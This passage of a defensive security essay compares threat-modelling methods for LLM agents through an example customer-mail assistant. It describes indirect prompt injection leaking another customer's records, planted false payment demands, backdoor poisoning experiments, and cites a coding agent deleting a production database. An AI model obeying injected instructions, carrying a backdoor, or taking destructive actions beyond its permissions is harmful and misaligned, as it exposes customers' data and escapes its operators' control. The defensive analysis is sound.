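5. Before sending the reply, the interpreter checks a policy written by the developers. The recipient must be among the people allowed to see every piece of data in the message. If not, it refuses or asks the employee.

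The extra paragraph in the e-mail asks for another customer's home address, but the program has no line that looks up an address. Nothing in the e-mail can add one, because the privileged model finished the program before anybody opened the message. The paragraph can still mislead the quarantined model into returning the other customer's order number, the same trick that OWASP's guide warned of with parameterised queries. In CaMeL the labels catch this at step 5, because the correspondent isn't allowed to see that customer's order.

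The labels are a form of information flow control, which means tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds that all of them involved a failure to control such flows, whereas excessive privileges contributed to only six. CaMeL tracks data outside the models and treats everything the quarantined model produces as derived from everything that model read, so it doesn't need to trace an output to a particular input.

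Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the protection. The loss could be larger for the mail assistant, because employees like to say "deal with this message", and the privileged model can't plan for that without knowing what the sender is asking for. It could write a program with several branches, such as one for delivery dates and one for changes of address, and have the quarantined model classify the message. The sender could then choose which branch runs, but couldn't add a new one. Developers also have to write the policies and label the data correctly. If they mislabel a private record as public, the interpreter will let it out.

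CaMeL treats the employee's request as fully trusted. If an employee pastes the customer's e-mail into the request, the privileged model receives the stranger's text.

### Simpler designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on CaMeL, describe six design patterns for agents. All of them follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with serious consequences. CaMeL is an elaborate example of one pattern, code-then-execute. The other five ask less of the developers:

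| Pattern | In the mail assistant | Cost | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks one action from a fixed list and never sees the result | Handles only requests the developers expected | Get the wrong action picked, if the model sees the e-mail |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads the e-mail | Can't change the plan when the e-mail contains a surprise | Change the details passed to a planned call |
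| Map-reduce | A separate run of the model reads each e-mail and returns a restricted answer, such as a category | Can't compare the wording of two e-mails | Falsify the answer about their own e-mail |
| Dual model | One model uses the tools and handles the e-mail only as a sealed item; another reads it and has no tools | The model with the tools can't react to what the e-mail says | Falsify the text inside the sealed item |
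| Context minimisation | The application deletes the e-mail from the context once it has the order number | The reply can't respond to the rest of the message | Supply a misleading order number |

For a company whose customers mostly ask where their parcels are, the action-selector is probably enough. The model chooses "send delivery date", and ordinary code looks up the sender's own orders and fills in a template. Messages that fit none of the actions go to the employee. This assistant does much less than the company imagined, but an attacker can do little by injecting a paragraph. Plan-then-execute doesn't protect the records by itself, because an attacker who can't add a lookup may still change which customer a planned lookup concerns. The company would need to combine it with reduced rights.

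### False content in a permitted reply

All these controls restrict which actions the assistant takes and where data goes, but a permitted message can still contain false statements. Suppose a courier company can add delivery notes to customer records, and someone there writes a note telling the assistant that the customer must pay a fee into a certain bank account. When the customer asks about an order, the assistant reads the correct record and sends the right person a reply containing the false demand. No private data has leaked, and every step was in the plan. CaMeL's labels would show that the courier's text influenced the reply, but a policy that blocked every such reply would also block a message saying that the parcel is at a neighbour's house.

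A template solves this for the delivery date, because the code copies a date into a fixed sentence and ignores the note. For free text, the company can have an employee read the reply, or forbid certain content, such as bank details. An e-mail can also mislead the employee by distorting the summary in flow 9, for example by having the assistant report that a manager has already approved a refund. David C thinks a language model may be the wrong tool if a company can't accept the remaining risk.

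The remaining risk also depends on whether anybody notices failed attempts. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. Controls outside the model make these failures easier to see. When a customer's e-mail leads the model to request another customer's record and the tool runner refuses, the log shows whose message was open at the time.

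Let d be the chance that the company notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out. If attempts are independent, the attacker succeeds before being caught with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.21% and d = 10%, the attacker's chance of success is 2.1%, compared with 88% for 1,000 unnoticed attempts. Even a mediocre alarm therefore makes a large difference, provided the company can shut the attacker out. An attacker who can return from a new e-mail address every time gets most of the 1,000 attempts back, unless the company can recognise the attack itself, not just the sender.

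## Versions of STRIDE rewritten for AI

A company will limit the mail assistant's rights only if somebody has noticed that a customer's e-mail can steer the model, and a team using STRIDE has to rely on what it already knows to notice this. Several researchers have tried to close this gap by keeping STRIDE's letters and changing their meaning, or by adding a letter. Security teams already know the letters, so they could learn an AI version with little training. To be worth using on the mail assistant, though, that version would have to lead a team new to language models to identify the threat of an e-mail that asks for another customer's address, and to choose a control that works, such as letting the tool runner open only the sender's own orders.

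### Starting from the training data

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) describes the STRIDE-AI method, first presented in 2021. (An unrelated method from 2026 has the same name.) Mauri and Damiani's method is meant for models that classify or predict, such as one that forecasts when equipment will fail. These models learn from examples, so an attacker can compromise them during training, long before deployment. A data flow diagram of the finished system usually leaves out training because it is already over.

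The method therefore starts from assets, meaning anything people produce or use while they build and run a model. For each asset, the team asks how it could fail. The questions come from failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure for finding weak points in a design that began in the military and spread to aerospace. The team then works out which security property the failure would violate, and the property determines the STRIDE letter. Mauri and Damiani redefined the six properties to suit models:

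| Threat | Property | Definition for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The output verifiably comes from the model |
| Tampering | Integrity | Unauthorised outsiders cannot change or add to the information in the model's life cycle |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced the output |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Using the model exposes nothing but its input and output |
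| Denial of service | Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Only authorised parties can give the model inputs and receive its outputs |

Their worked example is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Sensors send readings to the energy company, which adds labels to the readings meant for training. A label is the answer that the model should learn to give. The company then streams the labelled data to an outside platform, where the model learns from it. This training data goes through the method as follows:

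1. The team states what the asset is for. Labels make the readings usable for training.
2. It lists ways to fail. Labelled data fails if someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or switches enough labels.
3. It looks up the properties at stake, which are authenticity and integrity. The threats are therefore spoofing and tampering.
4. It asks what an attacker would need. Tampering could mean injecting false readings or switching the labels on genuine ones. The devices that collect the readings sign them, which rules out injected readings. The company adds the labels afterwards, so the signatures don't protect them.
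5. It scores each threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering gets 7, 2, 6, 2 and 5, an average of 4.4, or "medium risk". Spoofing averages 4.0.

Step 4 helps the company most because it ties the threat to one place in the system. A team that had stopped at "tampering" might have thought the signatures were enough. Once the team knows that the labels are added after signing, it can restrict who adds them and sign the records again afterwards. The scores are less useful because such ratings are subjective, as Mauri and Damiani acknowledge, and averaging makes a threat with a damage score of 7 look moderate.

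### Threats that come from learning

Tampering with training data is called poisoning. An attacker can add so much random material that the model becomes useless, or plant a backdoor so that the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in its input.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents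 but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is easy to notice and wouldn't give an attacker access to customer records. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger that can turn up in ordinary work, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. When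 the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

That 0.1% came to about 100 million tokens, against 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the largest model still sometimes produced the command when the poisoned share was only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, so the two experiments are closer than they look. Success also rose with model size. Three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are too few to show whether this continues in the much larger models companies use, but nothing in the results suggests that size protects a model.

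The mail assistant's company probably buys its model and can't inspect the training data. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025), which applies STRIDE to a medical assistant, leaves poisoning to the contract with the supplier. A contract settles who is responsible but doesn't stop a poisoned model from acting. Reducing the assistant's rights limits what such a model can do. If the tool runner can open only the sender's orders, it blocks any other lookup, whether the model has a backdoor or is following instructions in an e-mail.

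In evasion, the attacker alters the model's input at run time, not its training. Mauri and Damiani mention glasses designed to hide a face from a recognition camera. Evasion is the closest of the older attacks to prompt injection, since both arrive through the ordinary input. But an agent fooled by prompt injection can take actions such as sending email, in addition to producing a wrong answer as the camera does.

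Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the research to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied simple models such as decision trees with a moderate number of queries. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of commercial language models. Training another model on a language model's answers, called distillation, is an easier way to steal its abilities. *DistillGuard* (2026) considers distillation the more practical threat because the attacker doesn't need to know the original's architecture. Each query looks plausible by itself, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Extraction mainly harms the model's owner, which for the mail assistant is the supplier.

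Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Mauri and Damiani have a separate definition of confidentiality that rules it out. Let f be the training set, e one record in it and r a random record. Train one model on f, and another on

f − {e} + {r}

which is the same set with e replaced by r. The training set is confidential if an observer learns no more about e from the first model than from the second. A nearest-neighbour model, which answers by looking up the most similar training example, fails this test badly because it contains its training set. The mail assistant's company should care about membership inference if it fine-tunes the model on old customer mail, since an outsider might then find out that a particular person had complained.

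### The mail assistant's attack under the 2021 method

STRIDE-AI covers a stage of the model's life that the mail assistant's diagram leaves out, but it doesn't help much with the e-mail. Its data assets range from requirements and raw data to the model's results, but they don't include the text a running model receives. The closest asset is the deployed model, which gets all six STRIDE letters, as every process already does in the original table.

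The new definitions make the attack harder to identify. The other customer's address enters the model's context and appears in the reply, so the leak exposes only the model's input and output, which doesn't breach confidentiality as Mauri and Damiani define it. Their definition suits a classifier whose user supplies the input and receives the result, but the assistant's input comes from several people who shouldn't all see each other's data. Authorisation doesn't distinguish the attack from an ordinary question about a parcel. Both violate it if customers aren't authorised to give the model inputs, and neither does if they are.

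The questions about failure work better than the STRIDE letters. Asked "What must the asset not do?", a sensible team would answer that the assistant must not give one customer's details to another, and might then ask what could make it do that. Mauri and Damiani offer little help with the remedy because, they say, no framework of security controls designed for machine learning existed when they wrote. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) classifies their method as one for machine learning, not generative AI. That seems right, since the method is much more useful to a company that trains or fine-tunes its own models than to one that only connects a bought model to its mailbox.

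### The 2026 framework of the same name

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, wrote their framework for generative AI. They give each letter a new meaning. A team that used only the new meanings would miss some ordinary threats to the mail assistant:

| Letter | New meaning | Ordinary threat outside it |
|---|---|---|
| S | Model impersonation: a fake service poses as a trusted model and collects prompts | Someone forges a customer's e-mail address |
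| T | Data or model poisoning | Someone edits a customer record |
| R | Provenance loss: nobody can trace an output to its source | An employee denies having asked for a reply |
| I | Model inversion: repeated queries recover training data | A customer record goes to the wrong person |
| D | Resource exhaustion: inputs that are expensive to process | Someone deletes the mailbox |
| E | Alignment bypass: a user gets past the model's safety training | An employee gains an administrator's rights |

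Only one of the mail assistant's sixteen elements is a model. The team would need the old meanings of the STRIDE letters for the other fifteen and both the old and new meanings for the model, so keeping the familiar letters wouldn't save the team much learning.

The last row, which classes jailbreaks as elevation of privilege, is the loosest fit. A jailbreak gives the user an ability that nobody granted, which matches the usual definition. But the usual control is a permission check, and a jailbreak involves no access request that a check could refuse, because the forbidden knowledge is already in the model's weights. The category therefore no longer helps the analyst choose a control, which was the main reason for sorting threats.

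"Alignment bypass" is an even worse description of the attack on the mail assistant. Looking up a customer and mailing out the details is the assistant's normal work and breaks no safety rule, but here the wrong person asked for it. A team that thinks of the attack as a bypass will try to make the model refuse more requests, when it should be checking whose request the tool runner is carrying out.

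The framework also requires analysts to follow the data from its source to the model's output and mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" along the way. The paper neither defines the term nor says where to put one. The sensible place would be around the model, so that the tool calls in flow 5 cross it, but they would also cross an ordinary trust boundary there. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew an ordinary boundary around their model and treated everything crossing it in either direction as untrusted. The word "probabilistic" also emphasizes how often the model errs, while the tool runner needs information about whose rights apply.

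For ranking, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

R = L × I

A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low. Likelihood is 1 for attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, such as poisoning a model's weights, and 5 for attacks that almost anyone can run with automated tools. Poisoned weights can therefore never score above 1 × 5 = 5, which is low, even if the outcome is catastrophic. The likelihood numbers are ranks, so an attack rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as likely as one rated 1. A company that uses the matrix should keep Microsoft's rule that a severe threat needs an explicit response however unlikely it seems.

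The framework's test case resembles the mail assistant. It is a chatbot, built on the small model Llama-3-8b, that answers questions about a fictional company's products and takes in customers' e-mails. Applying the framework did reveal the e-mails as a route for prompt injection. The STRIDE categories probably contributed little to this, because the framework also divides a system into layers and lists indirect prompt injection as a threat to one of them. An analyst who reads the list of layers will find the attack without having to classify it as elevation of privilege.

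Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's remedy was weak. They stripped markup from retrieved documents and put the e-mail between tags in the prompt. Across 50 test attacks, each run three times, the success rate fell from 80% to 15% overall and from 75% to 10% for indirect injection. If attempts were independent, a 10% rate would still give an attacker a 79% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. They don't report any attempt to adapt the attacks to the new defences, and Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that tags influence a model less than the style of the text inside them does.

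The risk score fell from 4 × 5 = 20 (critical) to 2 × 5 = 10 (medium). It isn't clear why the fix should have halved the likelihood, since that scale measures the tools and expertise an attacker needs. The paper does say that no current mitigation fully removes the risk. Applying the framework to the mail assistant would reveal the attack but encourage the company to rely on the model's obedience.

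### A seventh letter

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It also automates the analysis. Three vision-language models separately examine a picture of the system, such as a data flow diagram, and each returns a list of threats with the affected components, a severity and a remedy. A program combines the three lists into one prompt for gpt-oss, which reconciles them and writes the final threat model. Each entry in the threat model has a category, a component, a description and a recommended mitigation.

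Bandara and colleagues generated about 1,200 diagrams with labelled threats and trained the vision models on two thirds of them. The prompt they print for gpt-oss contains the three vision models' lists but not the diagram, so gpt-oss is unlikely to recover a flow that all three models miss. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security study of a payment protocol for agents, found no public materials for reproducing the analyses of either ASTRIDE or the 2026 STRIDE-AI.

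Leaving aside the models' accuracy, the A fixes STRIDE's most serious fault when applied to the mail assistant. A team that knows nothing about language models would have to consider prompt injection because the category explicitly includes it. The other six letters are unchanged, so forged senders and stolen passwords stay in the categories where the team expects them.

However, the category includes prompt injection, context poisoning, reasoning subversion and unsafe tool invocation, which overlap. In the mail assistant, all four describe the same event, in which the e-mail carries an instruction, the instruction enters the context, the model adopts it as part of its task, and the tool runner carries out the resulting call. A team that counts entries could therefore mistake one attack for four problems. The letter A also doesn't suggest what to protect, because it names the kind of system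 under attack, whereas each of the other letters names the loss of a property.

Two of the remedies in ASTRIDE's examples, sanitising the input and checking that the context is intact, don't stop an instruction written as an ordinary sentence in a genuine e-mail. A third, access control on calls to outside services, works only if the tool runner checks the customer's rights instead of the employee's. The entry "Unsafe tool invocation" at the tool runner applies to nearly any agent and has no field for who wrote the text that led to the call.

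### Asking what crosses a boundary

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted STRIDE in a way that comes closer to the right control. They used it to decide what to look for in the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer. At each trust boundary, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two.

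For the mail assistant, the data is the customer's e-mail, the operation is looking up any customer and mailing out the result, and the component in between is the tool runner. The team therefore knows to put the check in the tool runner and to make it allow for the customer's influence. Neither a STRIDE letter nor a label such as "prompt injection" identifies whose influence the check has to allow for.

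Zhang and colleagues also split tampering in two, because untrusted text can do harm when it enters the prompt and again when it influences a tool call. Different components handle these steps, and an auditor looking for one kind of fault would miss the other. In the mail assistant, the application puts the e-mail into the context and the tool runner carries out the tool call, so the team would examine both components.

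This version of STRIDE is meant for auditing code. It leaves out most denial of service, which shows only when a program runs, and repudiation, because faults in audit logs were outside its scope. It also leaves out any failure that depends on the model's own judgment, so a company can't use it to estimate how often its model will obey a hidden instruction. A team could use it to discover that the tool runner never checks whose message the model was answering, but only if they realise that the employee's permission isn't enough.

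## AI threat catalogues used beside STRIDE

A team can also keep STRIDE's categories unchanged and fill the gap with a threat catalogue, a published list of known threats or attack techniques. STRIDE still covers the whole mail assistant, including the forged sender addresses and the missing log. A team new to language models learns from the catalogue that text in an e-mail can steer the model.

Depending on the catalogue, an entry may be a risk, a technique, a class of attack, a threat to one layer of technology or a question, so the same attack looks different from one catalogue to the next.

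### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, the foundation behind the guide to preventing SQL injection, also publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which lists risks in large language model (LLM) applications, with attack scenarios and remedies for each. The current edition, dated 3 August 2026, is written for developers, software architects and security teams (OWASP, 2026).

| 2026 rank | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
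|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through a reply, a tool call, a log or another channel | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, rights or independence than its job needs, so a bad output does damage | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, add-on or dataset from outside is faulty or not genuine | 3 |
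| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody corrupts the data that a model learns from or retrieves | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing power or money without limit, or let someone copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a false but believable output | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders find out instructions, tool descriptions or other text that the application put in the context | 7, as "system prompt leakage" |
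| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search by similarity of meaning retrieves or reveals the wrong material | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Only the top two entries kept their places. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, points out that the label LLM06 meant excessive agency last year and means unbounded consumption now. A company that uses these labels in its records therefore also has to note the year.

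Until this edition, practitioners' votes alone decided the ranking. OWASP has now also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and could classify 6,639 of them. Votes count for three quarters of the result and incidents for one quarter. Prompt injection came first in the votes but would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded incidents to defence: "teams fight injection hard", it says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but it may also be that criminals don't use prompt injection much yet, or that the databases file such attacks under their effects, as Microsoft did when it titled EchoLeak an information disclosure vulnerability. If OWASP is right, the mail assistant's company is in more danger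 than the incident count suggests, because the count reflects other companies' defences and this company has only just started to think about injection.

Misinformation has the opposite pattern, ranking low in the votes but high in the incidents. STRIDE also doesn't cover it well, because STRIDE lists things an attacker could do and misinformation can cause harm without an attacker. For example, the assistant might invent a delivery date, and the customer might take a day off work to wait for the parcel.

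Other entries extend threats the team has already found. Under denial of service, the team limited how many messages the application accepts from one sender. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), limiting requests is no longer enough, because a single crafted message can trigger very expensive computation. OWASP therefore also recommends a cap on spending. Improper output handling includes the SQL injection the team found at the tool runner, but now also covers programs that automatically load images named in a model's output. One of the ReLeak attacks on Copilot got data out this way.

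### Where the ten risks overlap

The customer's e-mail that asks for someone else's address fits three of the top entries. Prompt injection is how the sender steers the model, excessive agency is why the model can reach the other customer's record, and sensitive information disclosure is the result. Each entry has different remedies, and those for excessive agency are the most useful here. OWASP recommends that code outside the model recheck each privileged call when it happens, which leads the team to the tool runner. Its advice to minimise the assistant's tools doesn't help much, because the assistant has to look up customers and send mail to do its job.

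Shostack criticises a different overlap in the July 2026 paper that introduced PHANTOM-B, his checklist for language models. He notes that OWASP's entries for sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage are both special cases of information disclosure in STRIDE. He was writing about the 2025 edition of OWASP's list, but the point still holds now that OWASP has widened system prompt leakage into hidden context exposure. If a stranger gets the assistant to repeat developer instructions that contain a password, both OWASP entries apply, and so does STRIDE's information disclosure category.

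The separate entry does add a rule that a newcomer wouldn't get from "information disclosure" alone. Developers should assume that outsiders can find out anything in the context, so they shouldn't put passwords there or rely on the instructions staying secret. An attacker who learns the names of the assistant's tools can also write a better injection. Invicti describes exposure as making other attacks worse, with a severity from informational to critical.

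### A second list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It covers models that use tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems, while the LLM list covers models that are part of an application. OWASP advises reading both, which is sensible for the mail assistant because it uses tools but is also part of an ordinary application.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the ten entries, most of them with a known case. Four could apply to the mail assistant as drawn:

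- Agent goal hijack (ASI01): text from an attacker replaces the agent's aim with another. The case is EchoLeak.
- Tool misuse (ASI02): the agent uses a tool it is allowed to use, but harmfully.
- Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03): the agent acts with authority that it shouldn't have for the task.
- Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09): a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.

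Three others would become important if the company extended the assistant. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) would matter if it used outside tools, unexpected code execution (ASI05) if it could run programs, and memory and context poisoning (ASI06) if it kept notes. Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) and cascading failures (ASI08) mostly concern systems with several agents. Rogue agents (ASI10) depart from their purpose, as when a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database.

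Goal hijack seems to be the obvious entry for the e-mail. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates it with a message an attacker plants in an e-mail thread. When the user asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot instead sends earlier messages and attachments outside the company. A team that has never heard of prompt injection would see from this example that its own assistant could be attacked the same way, which STRIDE could not show it.

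The remedies are less dependable. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* turns each entry into controls and automatic checks for agents. The first control for goal hijack is to send all natural-language input through safeguards before it can influence a tool call. For agents on Anthropic's platform, one check for this control is whether the prompt tells the agent to distrust such input. An agent could pass this check and still follow instructions in untrusted input. Another check, for safeguards on tool output, always fails because the platform doesn't support them.

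The entry on identity and privilege abuse leads to a better control. In its version, LatticeFlow tells developers to have a central policy engine recheck permissions at every privileged step. In the mail assistant, the tool runner could do this by checking whether the customer who wrote the message may see the record. But Sotiropoulos describes the entry mainly in terms of credentials passed between agents, and the mail assistant is a single agent whose credentials never leave it. A newcomer could easily skip the entry as a result, although both cases produce a confused deputy.

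### ATLAS and the steps of an attack

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. ATLAS suits people who investigate or rehearse attacks, because its entries describe what an attacker does. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as gathering information, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. Case studies break down real attacks and demonstrations into the techniques involved.

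MITRE ATLAS is growing quickly. Its *Updates* (2025) lists totals of 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. Five months later, version 5.4.0 had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies, according to insidejob's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). Cunningham (2026) announced more techniques and case studies in May, so the current totals are probably higher.

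The entry for prompt injection is AML.T0051. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a copy on another MITRE site, defines it as malicious input that makes a language model act in unintended ways. Such input often gets the model to ignore some of its original instructions. The definition also covers input that doesn't, such as the paragraph in the customer's e-mail, which only adds a request.

Under MITRE's definition, the attacker can gain a first foothold in the system or the ability to give privileged commands. MITRE distinguishes three types of injection. In a direct injection, the attacker prompts the model. In an indirect injection, the model takes in the injected text from another source during its normal work. In a triggered injection, a user action or system event sets off the attack. The attack on the mail assistant is indirect, though it also starts only when the employee says "deal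 with this message".

This technique covers only the middle of the attack. To describe all of it, an analyst would combine several:

1. The customer sends the e-mail. ATLAS has a technique for this, and MITRE D3FEND's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* names e-mail as one of the possible routes. The text may stay in the victim's system for a long time and affect several users.
2. The application puts the e-mail into the context, and the model follows the extra paragraph. This is indirect prompt injection.
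3. The model produces a tool call for the other customer's record, and then another for the reply. ATLAS has separate techniques for invoking an agent's tools and for getting data out through them.

The company could notice or stop the attack at each step. After step 1, for instance, it could search the mailbox for similar messages, even if the assistant has not opened them. STRIDE's "information disclosure" describes only the end of step 3.

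Every technique also has a maturity level. "Feasible" means that researchers have made it work, and "realized" means that attackers have used it against real AI systems. "Demonstrated" falls between the two. insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection* lists AML.T0051 as realized, so the threat isn't just theoretical, but the rating doesn't show how often anyone tries it or whether it would work on a particular assistant.

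Version 5.4.0 has 140 techniques and sub-techniques, so checking each one against the mail assistant's sixteen elements would mean 2,240 questions. A team could start with the realized ones, but a newcomer who doesn't know roughly what the attack looks like would still have trouble choosing among them.

### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

The March 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* sorts attacks into classes to give researchers, developers and regulators a common vocabulary. NIST describes each class by the attacker's goal, what the attacker can reach or control, and how much they know about the model.

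NIST distinguishes four goals for attackers of generative AI: stopping the system from working (availability breakdown), making it produce wrong results (integrity violation), obtaining private information (privacy compromise) and getting forbidden help from it (misuse enablement). Attackers may control training data, the model itself, or resources that the model reads while it runs, and they may be able to send it queries. Their knowledge of the model ranges from full (white-box) to almost none (black-box).

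In these terms, the e-mail is an indirect prompt injection aimed at privacy compromise. The sender controls one resource, their own message, and needs only black-box knowledge. They also have something close to query access, because they can see from the assistant's replies in flow 8 which wording worked. The team might not have considered that these replies help the sender improve the next attempt.

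Using the taxonomy avoids the argument over which STRIDE category applies. An attacker might inject a paragraph to get private data, make the assistant state a false price or keep it busy with endless lookups. These goals differ, but all three attacks are indirect prompt injections.

The description of the attacker also helps rank the threats, because it shows that poisoning requires control of training data while the e-mail attack requires only an e-mail account. But the taxonomy doesn't describe the company's system, so it can't show that the model next looks up customer records. NIST advises designers to assume that prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted sources, and suggests limiting the model's permissions or its contact with those sources.

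### MAESTRO's seven layers

Ken Huang published MAESTRO in February 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for people who design and secure AI agents. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides a system into layers of technology and lists threats for each:

| Layer | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model |
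| 2. Data operations | The mailbox and the customer records |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The application and the tool runner |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers and networks they run on |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests of the assistant, and the log that the team has yet to add |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and legal duties, which affect all the other layers |
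| 7. Agent ecosystem | The employee, the correspondent and any other agents |

An analyst first assigns the parts of the system to layers, then goes through the threats in each layer, and then looks for threats that pass between layers. Huang's examples of threats between layers include data leakage and an attacker who gains privileges in one layer and uses them in another. Finally, the analyst rates the risks and plans remedies.

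The search for threats between layers is the useful part for the mail assistant. The harmful text is stored in the mailbox (layer 2), influences the model (layer 1) and causes a tool call in the tool runner (layer 3), and the stranger receives the result (layer 7). A team that followed this route would look at flow 5, which doesn't cross the original trust boundary.

MAESTRO's closest entries are input validation attacks in layer 3, and agent goal manipulation and tool misuse in layer 7. No single entry covers the attack, much as no single STRIDE category did, but an analyst using MAESTRO expects to trace it across layers.

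But MAESTRO's layers don't show which parts of a system trust which others. The mailbox and the customer records are both in layer 2, although strangers can write to the mailbox and must not be able to read the customer records. For this system, that difference matters more than the one between a data layer and a model layer, and a team would still need STRIDE's diagram to see it. MAESTRO is a better fit for a company with many agents and separate teams for data, infrastructure and models.

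### Eight questions about the model

Shostack's PHANTOM-B, version 1.0, is much shorter. It is for teams that call a language model, whether on their own machines or through a provider such as OpenAI, and not for those who train one. Its letters stand for eight threats. (Shostack thanks ChatGPT for the acrostic.) For the mail assistant, they might become these questions:

- Prompt injection: who can write text that reaches the model? Anybody with an e-mail account can.
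- Hallucination: what happens if the assistant invents a delivery date?
- Anthropomorphization, or treating the model as a person: does the design count on the model feeling bound by an instruction to keep records private?
- Non-explainability: could the company explain why the assistant told one customer to return a parcel and another to keep it?
- Training issues: did the team consider poisoned or poor training data when it chose the model?
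- Over-reliance: which decisions does the model make without a check? It chooses whose record to open.
- Missing security engineering: has the team done the ordinary work, including threat modelling?
- Biases: do customers who write in broken English get worse answers?

At the seventh question, the team returns to STRIDE. Shostack intends STRIDE for the whole system and PHANTOM-B for the part that contains the model. In his example, a product has a front end that passes requests to Llama, an open model whose weights the company downloaded. PHANTOM-B applies to the front end and the model, while STRIDE applies to these and to everything else, including the download. Both use the same ordinary data flow diagram. In the mail assistant, PHANTOM-B would cover the application and the model, and the team should probably include the tool runner because it is where a bad output becomes an action.

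Shostack + Associates say they removed anything standard security engineering should already catch, so their list overlaps less with STRIDE than the OWASP list does. Several of their questions also cover failures that can happen without an attacker, which STRIDE handles poorly.

Shostack wants teams to use the eight threats to help find problems, not to classify them. If the team finds that a customer's e-mail can make the assistant open another record, it doesn't have to decide whether this is prompt injection or over-reliance. The team may find the same problem under two of the eight threats, which adds a few minutes.

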